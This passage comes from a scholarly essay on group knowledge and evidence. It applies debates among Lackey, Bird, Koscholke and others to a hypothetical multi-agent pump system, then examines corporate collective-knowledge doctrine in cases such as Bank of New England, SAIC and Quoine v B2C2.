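- *Employee 3.* If the second character is 7, the third is M.

Employee 3 can't validly infer that the last character is M, because she doesn't know whether the second is 7. But the three statements together entail it. Mrs Smith doesn't simply give each employee one character, because the last employee would then know the last character, and Lackey allows that in some groups a single member may be enough for a group belief. (In practice, employee 3 might well guess why Mrs Smith mentioned M. Secret sharing would have been safer.)

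Koscholke holds that the employees as a group know the password, and he gives three arguments. One adapts John Searle's Chinese Room. We can communicate with a closed room only by passing notes in and out. In one version, the room contains a single person who knows the password, and in the other it contains the employees. Both rooms return the same answers, so he argues that the employees as a group must know the password too.

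But someone in the room with the password in an unopened letter would also return the right answer, because she would open the letter when our note arrived. Her answer wouldn't show that she knew the password beforehand. Similarly, the employees have to combine their statements before they can reply, and by then at least one of them will have learned the last character. Searle used his version of the room to argue that a system can give the right answers without understanding them, so it is an odd model to use for inferring knowledge from right answers.

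Koscholke considers the objection that the group would need more time than the single person. He replies that a long password would slow the single person down too, so we can choose a length at which both take equally long. But someone could open and read a letter as quickly as another person recalls a long password, and equal speed wouldn't show that the letter's owner knew its contents before opening it.

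Koscholke also appeals to the view, held by many philosophers, that we can appropriately treat something as a reason for acting only if we know it. It seems appropriate for the employees to treat the password as a reason when they reveal the recipe, so on this view they must know it. But they can't enter the password until they have put it together. Before then, they can appropriately act on the fact that they could work it out, rather than on the password itself, and that fact is a good reason to call a meeting.

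Koscholke's remaining argument is that Mrs Smith would naturally say she wants the whole group to know the password but no smaller group to. People do talk this way, and they also say "between us, we know the way" when one of them knows the first half of a route and another knows the second. That phrase may mean only that they could get there together, which is close to distributed knowledge in the logician's sense. Koscholke doesn't consider any of his arguments conclusive, but he thinks that on balance they favour saying that the group knows.

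### Thursday, or something nobody has thought of

Koscholke also argues against the principle behind Lackey's letter, that a subject doesn't know what it hasn't accessed. If you know that today is Thursday, he says, you also know that today is Thursday or some other proposition is true, even if you have never thought of that other proposition. You have never accessed this "or" statement, but it makes sense to say that you know it. The same goes for a group that knows it is Thursday.

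One could say that before you consider the disjunction, you are only in a position to know it. But even if Koscholke is right about the disjunction, that doesn't help much with the password. In *Pluralism About Group Knowledge* (2023), Hiller and Randall borrow a distinction between two kinds of belief that a person isn't currently thinking about: dormant beliefs, which she has learned and can recall, and tacit beliefs, which she has never considered but could very easily infer. The disjunction about Thursday would be a tacit belief, because it follows in one trivial step from something you already know.

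Lackey could therefore allow an exception for whatever follows trivially from what a subject has accessed. The exception can't cover everything that follows from what the subject knows, because then anyone who knew a theory's axioms would already know all its theorems. Hiller and Randall imagine a group of mathematicians who take three years to prove a theorem, and say that in the first week the mathematicians are at most disposed to believe it.

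Such an exception doesn't obviously cover the last character of Mrs Smith's password. With three employees, the inference is easy for anyone who has all three statements, just as the inference about the pipe is easy for a collector. The difficulty is bringing the statements together, and the Thursday example involves no such difficulty. So Koscholke's argument may refute the access principle as he words it, but it leaves Lackey's objection about the password largely intact.

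Koscholke adds Bird's example that in 1945 the Americans, British and Canadians knew how to build an atomic bomb, although the knowledge was secret and most people had no access to it. The example shows that a group can know something without every member having access to it, but not that a group can know something nobody has accessed, because the scientists who built the bomb had accessed it.

### Acting on what nobody is aware of

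Bird may care less about access than about whether the knowledge can play a role in the group, for instance in its decisions. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall 2022) quotes a later passage in which he calls this capacity essential. Access is just the usual way for knowledge to get that role. Lackey's next objection, which relies on two principles, is that a forgotten result can't play it.

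- *Knowledge-action principle.* A subject knows *p* only if it is epistemically rational for the subject to act as if *p*, meaning that the subject's grounds for *p* are good enough to act on.
- *Group/member action principle.* A group does something only if at least one member does something that helps to cause it.

If *d* is Dr N.'s forgotten result, the argument against Bird runs as follows.

1. Suppose the scientific community knows *d*.
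2. By the knowledge-action principle, it is rational for the community to act as if *d*, for instance by asserting *d* or approving a drug that depends on it.
3. By the group/member action principle, the community can do these things only through its members.
4. No member is aware of *d*, so if members asserted it or approved the drug, they would be right only by luck.
5. It is therefore not rational for the community to act as if *d*, which contradicts step 2.

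Povich thinks "act as if" is ambiguous. It can mean acting *on* one's knowledge, so that the knowledge helps to cause the action, or merely acting *in accordance with* it. Suppose a driver knows that a bridge is closed but chooses her route by tossing a coin and happens to avoid the bridge. Her choice accords with what she knows, but it isn't rational, because her knowledge didn't influence it. If the knowledge-action principle concerns mere accordance, it is false even for individuals. If it concerns acting on knowledge, Povich accepts it, but then Lackey's example doesn't count against Bird's view. The scientists' actions in her example happen to fit *d*, but the paper doesn't influence them, so the community isn't acting on *d*.

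For the community to act on *d*, the paper would have to influence its decisions. Povich describes how this could happen without anyone being aware of *d*. An automated program checks old papers for signs of reliability, such as statistical significance and effect size, and passes Dr N.'s result to a second program, which uses it to recommend a drug. A scientist then clicks a button to approve the recommendation. A member's action helps to cause the approval, so the case satisfies both principles.

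This shows that Bird's view is consistent with the principles, but only for a community that has such programs. In Bird's original story, the paper can influence a decision only if someone like Professor O. reads it, and that reader is then a member who knows the result. In an AI system, the program that reasons from *d* to the drug would be a collector.

Lackey discusses an automated case that she adapts from Deborah Tollefsen. The 47 members of a United Nations population commission each enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to the *New York Times*. Nobody on the commission has seen the result. Lackey doubts that the commission acts when the computer sends it, any more than a lift acts when its doors open. She adds that if the members voted on funding for programmes for Latinos,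 the computer's result would not affect their votes.

Hiller and Randall reply that individuals also fail to use what they know when someone catches them off guard. They revise the knowledge-action principle so that knowing *p* makes it rational to act as if *p* only in an appropriate setting. The commission could create such a setting by deciding in advance to vote "yes" if the birth rate is rising and "no" if it is falling. An intern who hasn't seen the data could then press the button. Hiller and Randall say that the commission would be acting on its knowledge, though no member had it.

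The revised principle depends heavily on what "appropriate setting" means. If it means whatever setting the designers had in mind, a lift door also passes the test, because it opens in just the circumstances its designers intended. The revised principle removes a reason for denying that the commission knows the birth rate is rising, but it doesn't settle whether the commission knows this or is merely using a well-built mechanism.

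### When the scientists believe the opposite

Lackey also argues that Bird can't explain how a group's knowledge is defeated. In her extended version of the Dr N. story, many scientists who don't know about his paper come to believe that *d* is false. They agree on this at conferences, base experiments on it and approve cancer drugs that depend on it. An individual's belief that *d* is false would normally defeat any claim that they know *d*. Carter describes the choice this leaves Bird.

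If the scientists' belief defeats the community's knowledge, the community would know much less than we suppose, because scientists disagree so often. It would also be arbitrary for members' beliefs to take away knowledge that the community can have without its members believing it. If the belief doesn't defeat the knowledge, the community knows *d* while believing the opposite, which seems irrational. Bird could say that knowledge doesn't require belief, but then it would be hard to distinguish knowing from being in a position to know.

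Povich suggests that Dr N.'s paper could instead defeat the belief that *d* is false. On an account of Goldman's, a belief can lose its justification if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led to a different belief. The community had such a process, since it could have searched its own journals, much as a person searches her memory. If other papers misleadingly supported the belief that *d* is false, the two sets of publications might defeat each other. This wouldn't be arbitrary, because publications would do both the supporting and the defeating. Alternatively, Povich says, we could do without defeaters here and criticise the community for breaking a rule against believing what one doesn't know.

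The appeal to Goldman again depends on whether the paper is like a memory or an unopened letter. As Povich notes, Goldman doesn't count gathering new evidence as one of the alternative processes. If the paper is like the letter, reading it would be gathering new evidence, and this reply fails. So Povich shows how someone who already accepts Bird's view can make sense of defeat, but he doesn't give Lackey a reason to accept that view.

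Carter agrees with Lackey about Bird but argues that many less radical accounts also have trouble with defeaters. On a joint acceptance account, a group believes *p* only if its members are committed to acting as if *p*. For the group to acquire a belief *q* that counts against *p*, some member must do something to bring this about, which breaks the commitment. Carter concludes that by the time the group believes *q*, it no longer believes *p*. But *q* can defeat the belief that *p* only if the group holds both beliefs at once. He argues similarly about evidence that a group ought to have taken into account. Each member's joint commitment depends on the others' commitments, while what one ought to believe on the evidence doesn't depend on any agreement.

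The difficulty could arise in the pump system if every agent had to treat the shared record as true. Suppose the record contains an entry that the valve is closed, and an agent finds that the sensor may be faulty. The agent can follow the rule and stay silent, or break it and persuade the others to delete the entry. In either case, the system never has both the entry and the doubt, so it never weighs them against each other. An engineer could avoid this by letting agents attach objections to an entry without removing it.

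### Knowing everything on Wikipedia

Lackey's case of a missing child has almost the same structure as the pump. One police officer knows that a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, is missing. Another lives next door to Jimmy and knows that he left home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. A third has seen a child of that age in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt, walking through a park with a man. None of them has told the others what they know. Lackey thinks it would be wrong to say that the police department knows the child in the park is probably Jimmy.

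Hiller and Randall agree, although they defend Bird's general approach. They say that a group knows something only if it has a structure for gathering information of that kind and the structure is working properly. In their variation, officers send every report to a central computer, which matches the three reports, turns on a light and prints the result. A clerk takes the printout to the mayor without reading it. They say that the department now knows where Jimmy probably is, although no officer does. If the computer had broken down without anyone noticing, the department wouldn't know, even though every officer's mind would be the same.

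This also lets them treat Dr N. differently from the police. Science keeps indexed journals because researchers expect to look up old results, so in some cases the community can still know a result that everyone has forgotten. A police department that consults its old records only now and then doesn't know about a clue in them, even though its officers could find it as easily as researchers could find the forgotten result. The system would then know about the archived test of the pipe's joint only if searching the archive were an established part of how the system works.

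Another of their examples, the Pi Society, has no collecting computer. Its 1,000 members each memorise a different run of 1,000 digits of pi, and a sheet of paper lists their names in the right order. Hiller and Randall say that the society knows the first million digits, though no member could ever remember them all, and that it would lose this knowledge if someone destroyed the sheet. The example counts against the idea that a group can know only what some member could access. It is less clearly an example of new knowledge, because the members already know all the digits between them and the sheet adds only the order of the runs.

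Against Hiller and Randall, Kallestrup distinguishes believing something without thinking about it from merely being disposed to believe it. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France. She may be disposed to believe whatever her phone would show her about the population of Paris, but she doesn't believe it yet. Hiller and Randall (2023) report in *Group Dispositional Belief, Information Possession, and “Epistemic Explosion”* that Kallestrup imagines a Wikipedia Society that uses its devices to gather as much as possible from Wikipedia. The society has the right structure, and the structure works, so Hiller and Randall's conditions give no reason to deny that it knows everything on the site. Kallestrup calls this result an epistemic explosion.

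Hiller and Randall respond that the group must also possess the information. A group possesses information if it stores the information where the group can use it, or if the group can easily see that the information follows from what is stored. Under this condition, a society possesses all of Wikipedia if it has downloaded the site, but not if it only reads it online. Kallestrup holds that even the downloaded articles would not be knowledge.

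The new condition conflicts with Hiller and Randall's functionalism, because the two societies can answer the same questions equally well. They consider four responses. They could accept that the online society knows everything on Wikipedia, or give up functionalism about knowledge. They could keep the possession condition only because it matches our intuitions, but they reject this as ad hoc. They prefer to say that the online society belongs to a larger group, including Wikipedia's contributors, and that this larger group has the knowledge. They admit that this may be an unstable foundation for their view.

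An engineer could produce the same contrast by giving the pump agents either a local copy of a thousand manuals or a tool that fetches the same manuals from a server. Moving the files seems unlikely to give the system thousands of new pieces of evidence. A comparison from Nagel suggests a better test. Google's treatment of her changed because of the data it had about her dinner. When she pays cash for a coffee at Starbucks, an employee meets her, but nothing the company does changes, and she wouldn't say that Starbucks knows she was there. By that standard, an unread manual isn't the system's evidence wherever the file is, because it hasn't yet affected what the system does.

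### Four requirements

These disputes involve four different things that a system might need before it has a piece of evidence.

- *Route.* Information can physically pass between the components.
- *Disposition.* The components would use the route in the ordinary course of their work.
- *Combination.* Something has actually put the pieces together.
- *Power.* The system can do something because of the result.

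The variants of the pump example meet different requirements.

| Variant | Route | Disposition | Combination | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | No | No | No | No |
| Unused link | Yes | Depends on the agents | No | Only after an exchange |
| Collector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the collector controls |
| Direct trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the circuit | Yes, but only to stop the pump |

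Even on Bird's account, the unlinked agents have no shared knowledge of the pipe, because none of them can access what the others have read. If an engineer read all three screens, she would be a collector, and the knowledge would be hers.

A link between agents doesn't ensure that they share their evidence. In the HiddenBench experiments, agents could communicate freely and still left out the decisive facts. So it matters whether the agents will ever use the unused link, and the description leaves that open. They might never ask one another anything, or they might compare notes every half hour, with the next exchange due at 10:30. At 10:25, each agent has read exactly the same things in both versions.

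Hiller and Randall's conditions could imply that the agents with a schedule already know that the pipe is over its limit. The system has a structure for combining facts, which is working as its designers intended, and the conclusion follows easily from facts the agents have stored. But nothing will stop the pump for another five minutes, and the pipe has been over its limit since 10:20. Hiller and Randall can reply that a system with an urgent task needs to process its information quickly, as they say about the police. The schedule would then be badly designed for a pump, though it might suit a reservoir that takes days to fill.

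This reply oddly implies that two systems with the same schedule and the same facts could differ in what they know because one has less time to act. It seems simpler to say that neither system knows the conclusion until its agents have combined their facts. A system disposed to combine facts is likely to know the conclusion soon, but it doesn't know it yet, just as a person about to look at her watch doesn't yet know the time.

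The collector combines the facts, as required, but it is a component, so it can't support the claim that the group has evidence no single component has. Of the variants, only the direct trigger combines the facts and acts on them without giving any component the conclusion.

### Does the direct trigger know anything?

The direct trigger stops the pump because the agents have their facts, not by luck. If the valve had been open, agent A would not have raised its flag. In Povich's terms, the system therefore does more than act in accordance with the truth about the pipe. But acting on one's knowledge of *q* requires a state of knowing *q* that helps to cause the action. Here, the agents' knowledge of *a*, *b* and *c* causes them to raise their flags, and the flags cause the pump to stop. We can explain all of this without a further state of knowing *q*.

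We also can't infer that the system knows *q* because it did the right thing. Lackey's principle only lets us infer rational action from knowledge. Koscholke's version does imply that a subject knows *q* if it can appropriately treat *q* as a reason, but it isn't clear that the circuit treats *q* as a reason for anything. The circuit responds to three flags, and it would respond in the same way if they stood for something else.

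Much of the reasoning took place before the system was switched on. The engineer who designed the circuit worked out that the pipe is over its limit whenever all three flags are up, and she left the circuit to detect when that happens. The population commission does the same when it votes in advance on what to do if the birth rate is rising. Hiller and Randall accept that members often know such conditional facts, but object that knowing them doesn't tell the members whether the condition holds. They are right, and the engineer may be asleep when the flags go up. Still, her earlier knowledge and three reliable flags are enough to explain why the pump stops at the right time.

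Another comparison makes it harder to credit the system with knowledge. Suppose we replace agents A and C with simple sensors and timers, and B with a switch that an engineer sets if the rule applies to this pipe. The same circuit would receive the same three signals and stop the pump at the same moment. We would call this an ordinary safety cut-out and, like Lackey with the lift, see no need to say that it knows anything. The agents may know things that the sensors don't, but none of that knowledge reaches the circuit, which receives only the flags.

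A defender of the direct trigger could reply that the source of the signals matters, because a person's conclusion can be knowledge if she draws it from facts she knows, but not if she draws it from guesses. This is a good point about conclusions, but it assumes that the system has drawn one. Even a functionalist has little reason to say that it has, because the flags only stop the pump.

We have more reason to deny that *q* is the system's evidence than to deny that the system knows *q* in some thin sense. According to Ross's review of Bird's 2022 book *Knowing Science*, Bird counts as evidence whatever can serve as a sound basis for inferring knowledge. Nothing in the direct trigger can infer anything from *q*. If we added an agent that noticed the pump had stopped and inferred that the pipe had been over its limit, it could then reason about which joints to inspect, but a single component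 would then have *q* as evidence.

### Answering without intervening

The direct trigger can act but can't report why. Another system has the opposite limitation. Its collector can report to an engineer that the pipe is over its limit but can't control the pump. If knowledge required the power to intervene, this system wouldn't know that the pipe is over its limit.

That requirement would be much too strict. An airline passenger who sees from her window that an engine is on fire knows that it is, although she can't land the plane. The knowledge-action principle is consistent with this, because it concerns whether the subject's grounds are good enough to act on, not what the subject is able to do. Answering a question is also an action, and Lackey's examples of acting as if *d* include asserting it. So a system that can give the answer because it has worked it out meets any sensible action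 requirement.

Suppose we now cut the collector's line to the engineer as well. The collector has still concluded that the pipe is over its limit, and if it can know things, it still knows this. But its conclusion no longer affects anything else in the system, which removes the main reason for saying that the system shares this knowledge. On the pooled account, the conclusion is still the system's evidence. On Bird's account, the collector is like Dr Q., who knew her result although the scientific community didn't. A component then has evidence that the system lacks, which is the reverse of the possession claim.

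## Is an organisation answerable for evidence scattered through it?

Many laws penalise a company only if it knew what it was doing. Courts therefore sometimes have to decide what a company knew when different employees had different parts of the relevant information. Some US courts have applied the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know.

### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

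The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved this doctrine in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to the same branch thirty-one times and each time handed a teller two to four cheques at once. Each cheque was for less than $10,000, but the teller always gave him a single sum of more than that in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

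The bank committed a crime only if it wilfully failed to report, which required knowing that it had a duty to report. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew within the scope of their job, and that it also knew the total of what all its employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three.

This resembles the pooled account of group evidence, limited to what people know through their jobs. But it goes further, because the judge also told the jury to treat the bank as knowing about the requirement if the employees' separate pieces of knowledge added up to it. Under the judge's rule, the system in the pump example would have the conclusion *q* as well as *a*, *b* and *c*.

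The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit called the instruction "entirely appropriate". The court reasoned that companies divide their operations into small parts, so what a company knows about an operation is everything the people running those parts know about it.

Pooled knowledge wasn't enough for a conviction, because the jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully. The jury could find this if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

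The facts are a poor test of the doctrine, because some employees seem to have known everything relevant. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". But Murphy, another head teller and McDonough were acquitted at trial, and only the bank was convicted.

### Scraps of innocent knowledge

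The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a similar instruction in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The company (SAIC) had contracts to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling and releasing radioactively contaminated materials. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose, but it had business relationships with companies involved in such recycling.

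The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The trial judge told the jury to combine what SAIC's employees had learned on its behalf into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The resulting damages and penalties came to about $6.5 million.

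The D.C. Circuit set aside this part of the judgment but upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contracts. Under the jury instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC acted knowingly even if nobody there knew of both the commission's contract and the conflicting relationships, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court quoted an earlier decision's warning against "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge".

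Suppose one employee knows that the company advises the regulator, another knows that it works for a recycling firm, and a third knows that the contract forbids doing both. Together, these facts mean that the company is breaking its contract. But none of them has done anything wrong, and nobody has decided to deceive the regulator. So even though we can infer the breach by combining what the employees know, we can't combine their innocent states of mind into an intention to cheat.

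The D.C. Circuit had made a similar point in 1996, when it said that employees' separate acts of negligence can't combine into a wrongful corporate intent. The False Claims Act doesn't require specific intent to defraud, but the court thought the pooling instruction would still let juries punish honest mistakes as if they were fraud.

The D.C. Circuit also had to explain why *Bank of New England* didn't apply. One reason it gave was that the wrongful intent in that case depended on particular employees. This is hard to reconcile with the First Circuit's opinion, which also allowed the jury to convict the bank for its indifference as an organisation. The D.C. Circuit's other reason was better, and concerned the main argument for the doctrine.

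### Companies that would rather not know

If a company knows only what some individual in it knows, it can protect itself by making sure nobody learns too much. It could keep the people who sign contracts away from the people who deal with clients, then truthfully say that no employee knew of a conflict. The collective knowledge doctrine removes this advantage.

The D.C. Circuit replied that the False Claims Act already covers a company that arranges not to learn the truth, because such a company acts with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they treat companies that are disorganised or unlucky.

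| What happened in the company | Adding up employees' knowledge | False Claims Act, as the D.C. Circuit reads it |
|---|---|---|
| One employee knew all the relevant facts | The company knew | The company knew |
| Several employees had one fact each because managers kept the facts apart to avoid the truth | The company knew | The company acted knowingly, through deliberate ignorance |
| Several employees had one fact each, despite reasonable checks | The company knew | The company did not know |

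A defender of the doctrine can say that it is hard to prove why a company kept its departments apart, since most companies have ordinary reasons for dividing up work. Pooling avoids having to prove this, but only by treating some careless companies as if they had known. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis complains that prosecutors can exploit uncertainty in the law to charge companies with knowing wrongdoing when they were only negligent in handling information. He blames some of the confusion on a failure to distinguish knowledge from information.

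Lackey has a more basic reason to reject the doctrine. As Dunn explains, she denies that a group can know something independently of what its members know. Her reasoning about the missing-child case implies that a bank doesn't know a reporting rule just because three tellers each know a part of it. She allows that a company can authorise someone to speak for it, so an invoice can be the company's own false statement, but she thinks nobody can be authorised to know something on another's behalf.

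A court could accept all this and still use the doctrine. The trial judge in the bank's case said the bank was "deemed" to know, which could mean the law should treat it as knowing whether or not it did. Lackey's view doesn't count against such a policy, but the D.C. Circuit's objection does. If a law reserves heavy penalties for people who knew, treating a company as knowing exposes it to those penalties for what may have been only a failure of communication.

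### Evidence a group should have had

We can blame a company for failing to find something out without claiming that it knew. According to Simion and colleagues, a group that does wrong is to blame if it believed it was doing wrong, or should have believed so given the evidence it had or should have had. On their knowledge-first account, the evidence a group should have had consists of facts that it was in a position to find out and that its social role required it to investigate. A drug company, for example, should have evidence about its drugs' side effects.

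Two cases involving Anna, Mary, George and Paul illustrate how blame for what a group does can fall on its members.

- *CHEM.* The four form a company that uses a chemical to make a product. George and Paul know that the chemical is poisoning the local water supply. Anna and Mary have done everything they could to check that it is safe, and have no evidence that it isn't.
- *SCIENCE.* The four are scientists at a company called ScienceLab, which develops a medicine with horrible side effects. Each does their own work impeccably, but the company's safety checks are flawed. None of them knows this, and none is at fault for it.

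Simion and colleagues hold that both companies are to blame. In CHEM, George and Paul, who knew about the poisoning, are also to blame, but Anna and Mary are not. In SCIENCE, none of the scientists are to blame. ScienceLab should have had evidence of the side effects because a company that makes medicines should have good safety checks, but no individual scientist failed to look for evidence they should have found.

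They use SCIENCE to argue against accounts on which a group's beliefs are just its members' beliefs. On such an account, saying that ScienceLab should have believed the medicine was dangerous means some or all of the scientists should have believed it. But the scientists had no evidence of danger and had done all the required checks. So these accounts can't explain why ScienceLab is to blame.

They also criticise Brown, who thinks a group's ignorance is blameless if we couldn't reasonably have expected it to know better. What we can expect depends partly on the group's ability to handle evidence, and ScienceLab's flawed checks reduce that ability, so its bad organisation might excuse it. But Brown also considers the stakes, the group's official role, the law and the standards of its industry. These could all require a drug company to have better checks, so her account may well give the same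 verdict as theirs.

It is also unclear why ScienceLab's checks were flawed. If a manager designed them carelessly, she is to blame, and there is less need to blame the company separately. If nobody could have done better, it is hard to see why the company deserves blame, though it might still owe its patients compensation, since it is fair to make a company pay for harm done by a product it profits from. The case for blaming the company is most convincing if several people each made a reasonable decision about one part of the checks, but the company had no procedure for noticing that the parts left a gap.

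The pump system with an unused link could be in much the same position. Each agent does its job properly, but the company that runs the pump should have made sure the agents compared their readings. If the pipe bursts, we can then blame the company without saying that the system already had evidence that the pipe was over its limit.

### A trade that nobody was watching

When software acts for a company, the company's employees may know nothing about what is happening. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted in such a case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's regular orders. The exchange ran short of orders, and its software flagged two customers who might be unable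 to repay their loans. The software then automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

B2C2's program needed other traders' orders to calculate a price. When there were too few, it used a price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. This was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The customers' accounts bought ether at roughly this price in thirteen trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

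Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew this, or should have known. The majority of the court held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen, because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. They asked whether Boonen had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he had meant to exploit such mistakes. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place.

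Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he learned of the fault only after the trades. The majority therefore found that B2C2 didn't have the required knowledge. They also held that any mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

The majority didn't combine what Boonen knew with the information in his program. The program had too few orders to work with, and Boonen knew the market well enough to see that the price was extraordinary. Together, these facts were good evidence that something had gone wrong. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

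One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he concluded that any such trader would have seen a fundamental error. This trader is like an imaginary collector, but may know things that neither Boonen nor his program knew. Mance's test is therefore about whether B2C2 could fairly keep its gains, not about what B2C2 knew, even collectively.

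The majority's approach would work best for the pump's direct trigger, whose engineer knew what three raised flags would mean. It works less well for agents that run on language models, because an engineer may have no idea what they will read or conclude. Making a model deterministic wouldn't solve this, because an engineer can set it up to give the same answer to the same text every time and still be unable to predict the answer. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further, particularly for computers that could be said, roughly in his words, to have a mind of their own.

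### Algorithms as part of the company

*The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) argues that companies will escape more and more liability as they move decisions from employees to algorithms, because the law defines corporate misconduct by what employees do. As a remedy, Diamantis proposes extending the corporate mind to include the algorithms that a company relies on for its thinking. He adapts the idea that a person's mind can include aids such as a calculator, as Otto's memory might include his notebook.

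If the pump agents are part of a company's mind in this way, information in its software can count as the company's, so the company may have *a*, *b* and *c* although no employee has read them. It doesn't follow that the company knows they imply *q*. Otto could likewise write one clue in each of three notebooks and never compare them.

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis also suggests treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. If the algorithm causes harm, the company would be liable as it would be for a human employee. The reason, given in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, is that companies are in the best position to correct the conduct of both their employees and their algorithms.

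This proposal would revive the dispute about collective knowledge. If agents A, B and C are employees, the instruction in *Bank of New England* implies that the company knows the pipe is over its limit. On the D.C. Circuit's approach, the company doesn't know this unless some individual does. A court would then have to decide whether three agents running on copies of one model are three employees or one. If they are one, a single "employee" has all three facts, although no running agent has put them together.

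Companies could also use agents to avoid knowing things. An engineer can easily stop two agents from seeing each other's files, and may have a good reason to, such as protecting customers' privacy. To decide whether a company had been deliberately ignorant, a court would have to find out why the engineer separated the agents. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge that could serve as audit evidence in court. These could help establish what information a company's systems held, but a court would still have to decide how much of it the company should have put together. The court might reasonably expect more of a company that uses agents, since searching their logs is usually much easier than questioning thousands of employees.
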